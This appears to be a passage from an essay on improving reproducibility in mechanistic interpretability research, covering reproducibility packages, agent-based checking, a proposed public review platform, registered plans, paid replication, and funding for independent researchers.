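Bai and colleagues had to put research into a standard form before their agents could check it. Their package contains a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a report. To make checking practical for strangers, a researcher can add the exact library versions, the logs, and one command that recalculates the main number. Preparing this might take a few hours at the end of a project, and less if the researcher keeps the records from the start.

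A one-command rerun won't catch errors such as the acronym study's use of only 20 examples, because it repeats them. Finding them takes new code written from the study's plan. Human researchers often don't publish a plan, so Bai and colleagues had to extract one from each paper. A plan reconstructed from a paper can't show whether the researchers changed their method after seeing the results.

Fixing the library versions would have protected older scripts from the Transformers update that changed what each layer returns. But if a researcher had already installed the update and not noticed the bug, the package would reproduce the wrong number. The package should therefore include tests like nnterp's.

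Parts of this already exist as software. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the company Lexsi Labs that saves the model, task, method, settings and scores of a circuit analysis in one file. Another researcher can load the file and apply six kinds of check. The library offers 13 ways to find circuits, but the developers have tested only six of them across several model families. It also depends on the older series of TransformerLens, so users need to record the TransformerLens version too.

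Publishers could require a package, but some ask for much less. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks for a reasonable way to reproduce results but doesn't require authors to release code, according to the checklist reproduced in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025).

### Automatic checks on submission

A forum or preprint server could run the package when an author submits it. None of the outlets compared earlier does this for ordinary submissions, and MIB's leaderboard is the closest example. A simple check, which needs no AI, would run the command and compare the output with the number in the text. It would have caught the notebook that would not open.

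An agent can also compare a study's results with its conclusions. In one study of how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. MechEvalAgent flagged this as contradicting the claim that the circuit was important, while the human judges noted only that the justification was insufficient.

Checking 50 interpretability posts a month would cost $100 to $400 in GPU rental, at an hour per post, plus the cost of the agent's model. The host would also have to isolate the code, since running strangers' programs is a security risk.

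Disputes would take more work. At the human judges' average pace, reviewing all 50 posts would take people 110 hours a month. It would be more practical to send the agent's comments privately to the author and publish only whether the agent reproduced the main number. That way, an unknown author wouldn't lose a post because an agent misunderstood the code.

### Continuous public review

Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. Each experiment would have its own page with code and comments. Contributors would get credit for small corrections, and readers could choose to see only comments from verified experts. The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users.

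The proposed platform would also track the evidence for each claim. For example, Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five measures, including spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Chanin's audit undermines those two. Two of the others held up better, although one is much more reliable in its newer version, and the audit did not cover the fifth. The claim is therefore weaker but still has some support. Readers currently have to work this out from two papers, whereas the platform would alert everyone following the claim.

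Lan and colleagues also suggest calculating a probability for each claim from the evidence linked to it. These numbers could look more exact than they are, because someone has to decide how strongly each experiment supports the claim. Lan and colleagues treat them only as suggestions for people to check. A list of the experiments linked to each claim, with any failures marked, would provide most of the benefit.

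The platform would also host written guidelines, which researchers could debate and revise. Lan and colleagues point to precedents in other fields. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. GRADE helps medical researchers rate how certain the evidence is. An interpretability version of MIAME might require researchers to report the exact model, the prompts, the number of examples and the values used for ablation. Readers of a claim about head 3 would then at least have known that it relied on zero ablation.

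A reporting checklist can't show that the answers are true. An agent that doesn't mention using only 20 examples may also enter the full size of the dataset on the checklist. Checklists can also narrow a reviewer's attention. Bai and colleagues noticed informally that MechEvalAgent sometimes found more problems without its checklist, because it could explore more of the work. They kept the checklist so they could compare MechEvalAgent's verdicts with those of people. Lan and colleagues recognise the danger of false rigour and want guidelines to be only one part of a judgement.

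### Whether standards would slow independent work

Strict standards could make independent research much less useful. nostalgebraist published the logit lens with a notebook and some striking charts, and readers improved the measurements in the discussion. If the post had required several models, a random-weight control and a formal review, it might have appeared much later or not at all. The paperwork would also take research time from hobbyists, who can't assign it to someone else as large groups can.

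Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can be minimal, need a stated reason and should remain open to revision, and that the community would drop any rule that proved arbitrary. This is a good answer while the guidelines are voluntary, but it is less convincing if they become a condition for publication or funding, because people who make those decisions tend to apply even a short list mechanically. Lan and colleagues also hope that regulators and professional auditors will draw on the guidelines, and these groups may want firmer rules than would suit a forum.

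The evidence required could depend on the claim. For a strange observation, the model, prompt and code would be enough, because others can quickly check whether it recurs. A claim that a component causes a behaviour should also come with controls and a test on new prompts. A result meant for a hospital or an AI company to rely on would need an independent replication. Under these requirements, the first post on glitch tokens could still have appeared as quickly as it did.

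### Open project boards

ARBOR, a project from Bau Lab, already lets people work in public before they have a finished result. Participants post questions about how reasoning models work internally, find collaborators and share partial results on experiment pages. Lan and colleagues describe it as a partial model for their platform, which would focus more on verification.

A collaborator on a board like this might have suggested mean ablation at the start of the head 3 study. Posting early costs little money, but it reveals ideas to possible competitors and helps only if experienced people read the pages. Confident newcomers also tend to participate more, since asking a basic question under one's own name can be embarrassing.

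### Registered plans, bounties and paid replication

A researcher can register a plan by publishing the prediction and analysis in a dated forum post before running the experiment, so nobody has to build or fund anything. For the search through 667 configurations, the plan could have required the winner to also beat the original model on a new set of questions before it counted as an improvement. Registration wouldn't catch a bug in the code, and it makes little sense for an unexpected observation.

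Some psychology journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. An interpretability workshop could do the same for replications. Researchers would then get a publication whether or not their results supported the original claim, which would remove one of the main reasons not to attempt a replication.

A bounty for finding errors would suit mistakes that are easy to prove, such as the missing mean in Heimersheim's formula, but would lead to disputes over whether a weak control counts as an error. It also pays nothing to someone who spends a week confirming a sound result. A fixed fee for each replication is fairer and gives the replicator no financial reason to want the replication to fail.

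Checking existing code costs much less than replicating a claim with new code. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, a check taking 2.2 to 3.35 hours would cost about $110 to $170. A full replication, with a week spent writing new code and retesting the claim, would cost $2,000 plus computing. A fund of $100,000 could pay for roughly 600 to 900 checks or 50 full replications.

The fund should choose at least some posts at random, because readers can't infer much about ordinary results from the success rate of famous ones. If 20 of 50 randomly chosen results failed, the estimated failure rate would be 40%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Readers could then judge whether a typical post deserves much trust. AI companies and safety funders would be the obvious sponsors because they use the findings, but a company shouldn't choose which criticisms of its own research to fund.

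### Funding and mentoring

Grants and mentoring have helped independent researchers build much of this infrastructure. Karvonen and Rager, who led SAEBench, both gave "Independent" as their affiliation. They did the work in the MATS mentoring programme with a grant from Open Philanthropy, and Karvonen received computing time from the company Lambda. InterpBench also came from MATS. Three of its four authors had grants from AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund, and the non-profit FAR AI provided the computing. MIB had a much larger team, mostly at universities, but one of its authors was independent.

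These projects show that a few people without permanent posts can build tools that a whole field uses. But they are successful projects, so they aren't evidence of what a typical grant achieves.

More computing power would not have prevented most of the errors in the table. A mentor could have suggested in a few minutes that xlayn run the full benchmarks before publishing, or that the head 3 study include mean ablation. An hour of an experienced researcher's time per project is probably worth more to a newcomer than several hundred dollars of computing, although experienced researchers are scarce and a programme may have to pay them.

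Funding matters more for replication and maintenance, which bring little recognition. Someone has to keep a benchmark working when libraries change, and to retire measures that fail an audit. Chanin's audit, supported by MATS and a British research council, appeared 14 months after SAEBench. Funders could budget for an audit in the original grant and pay someone outside the team to do it.
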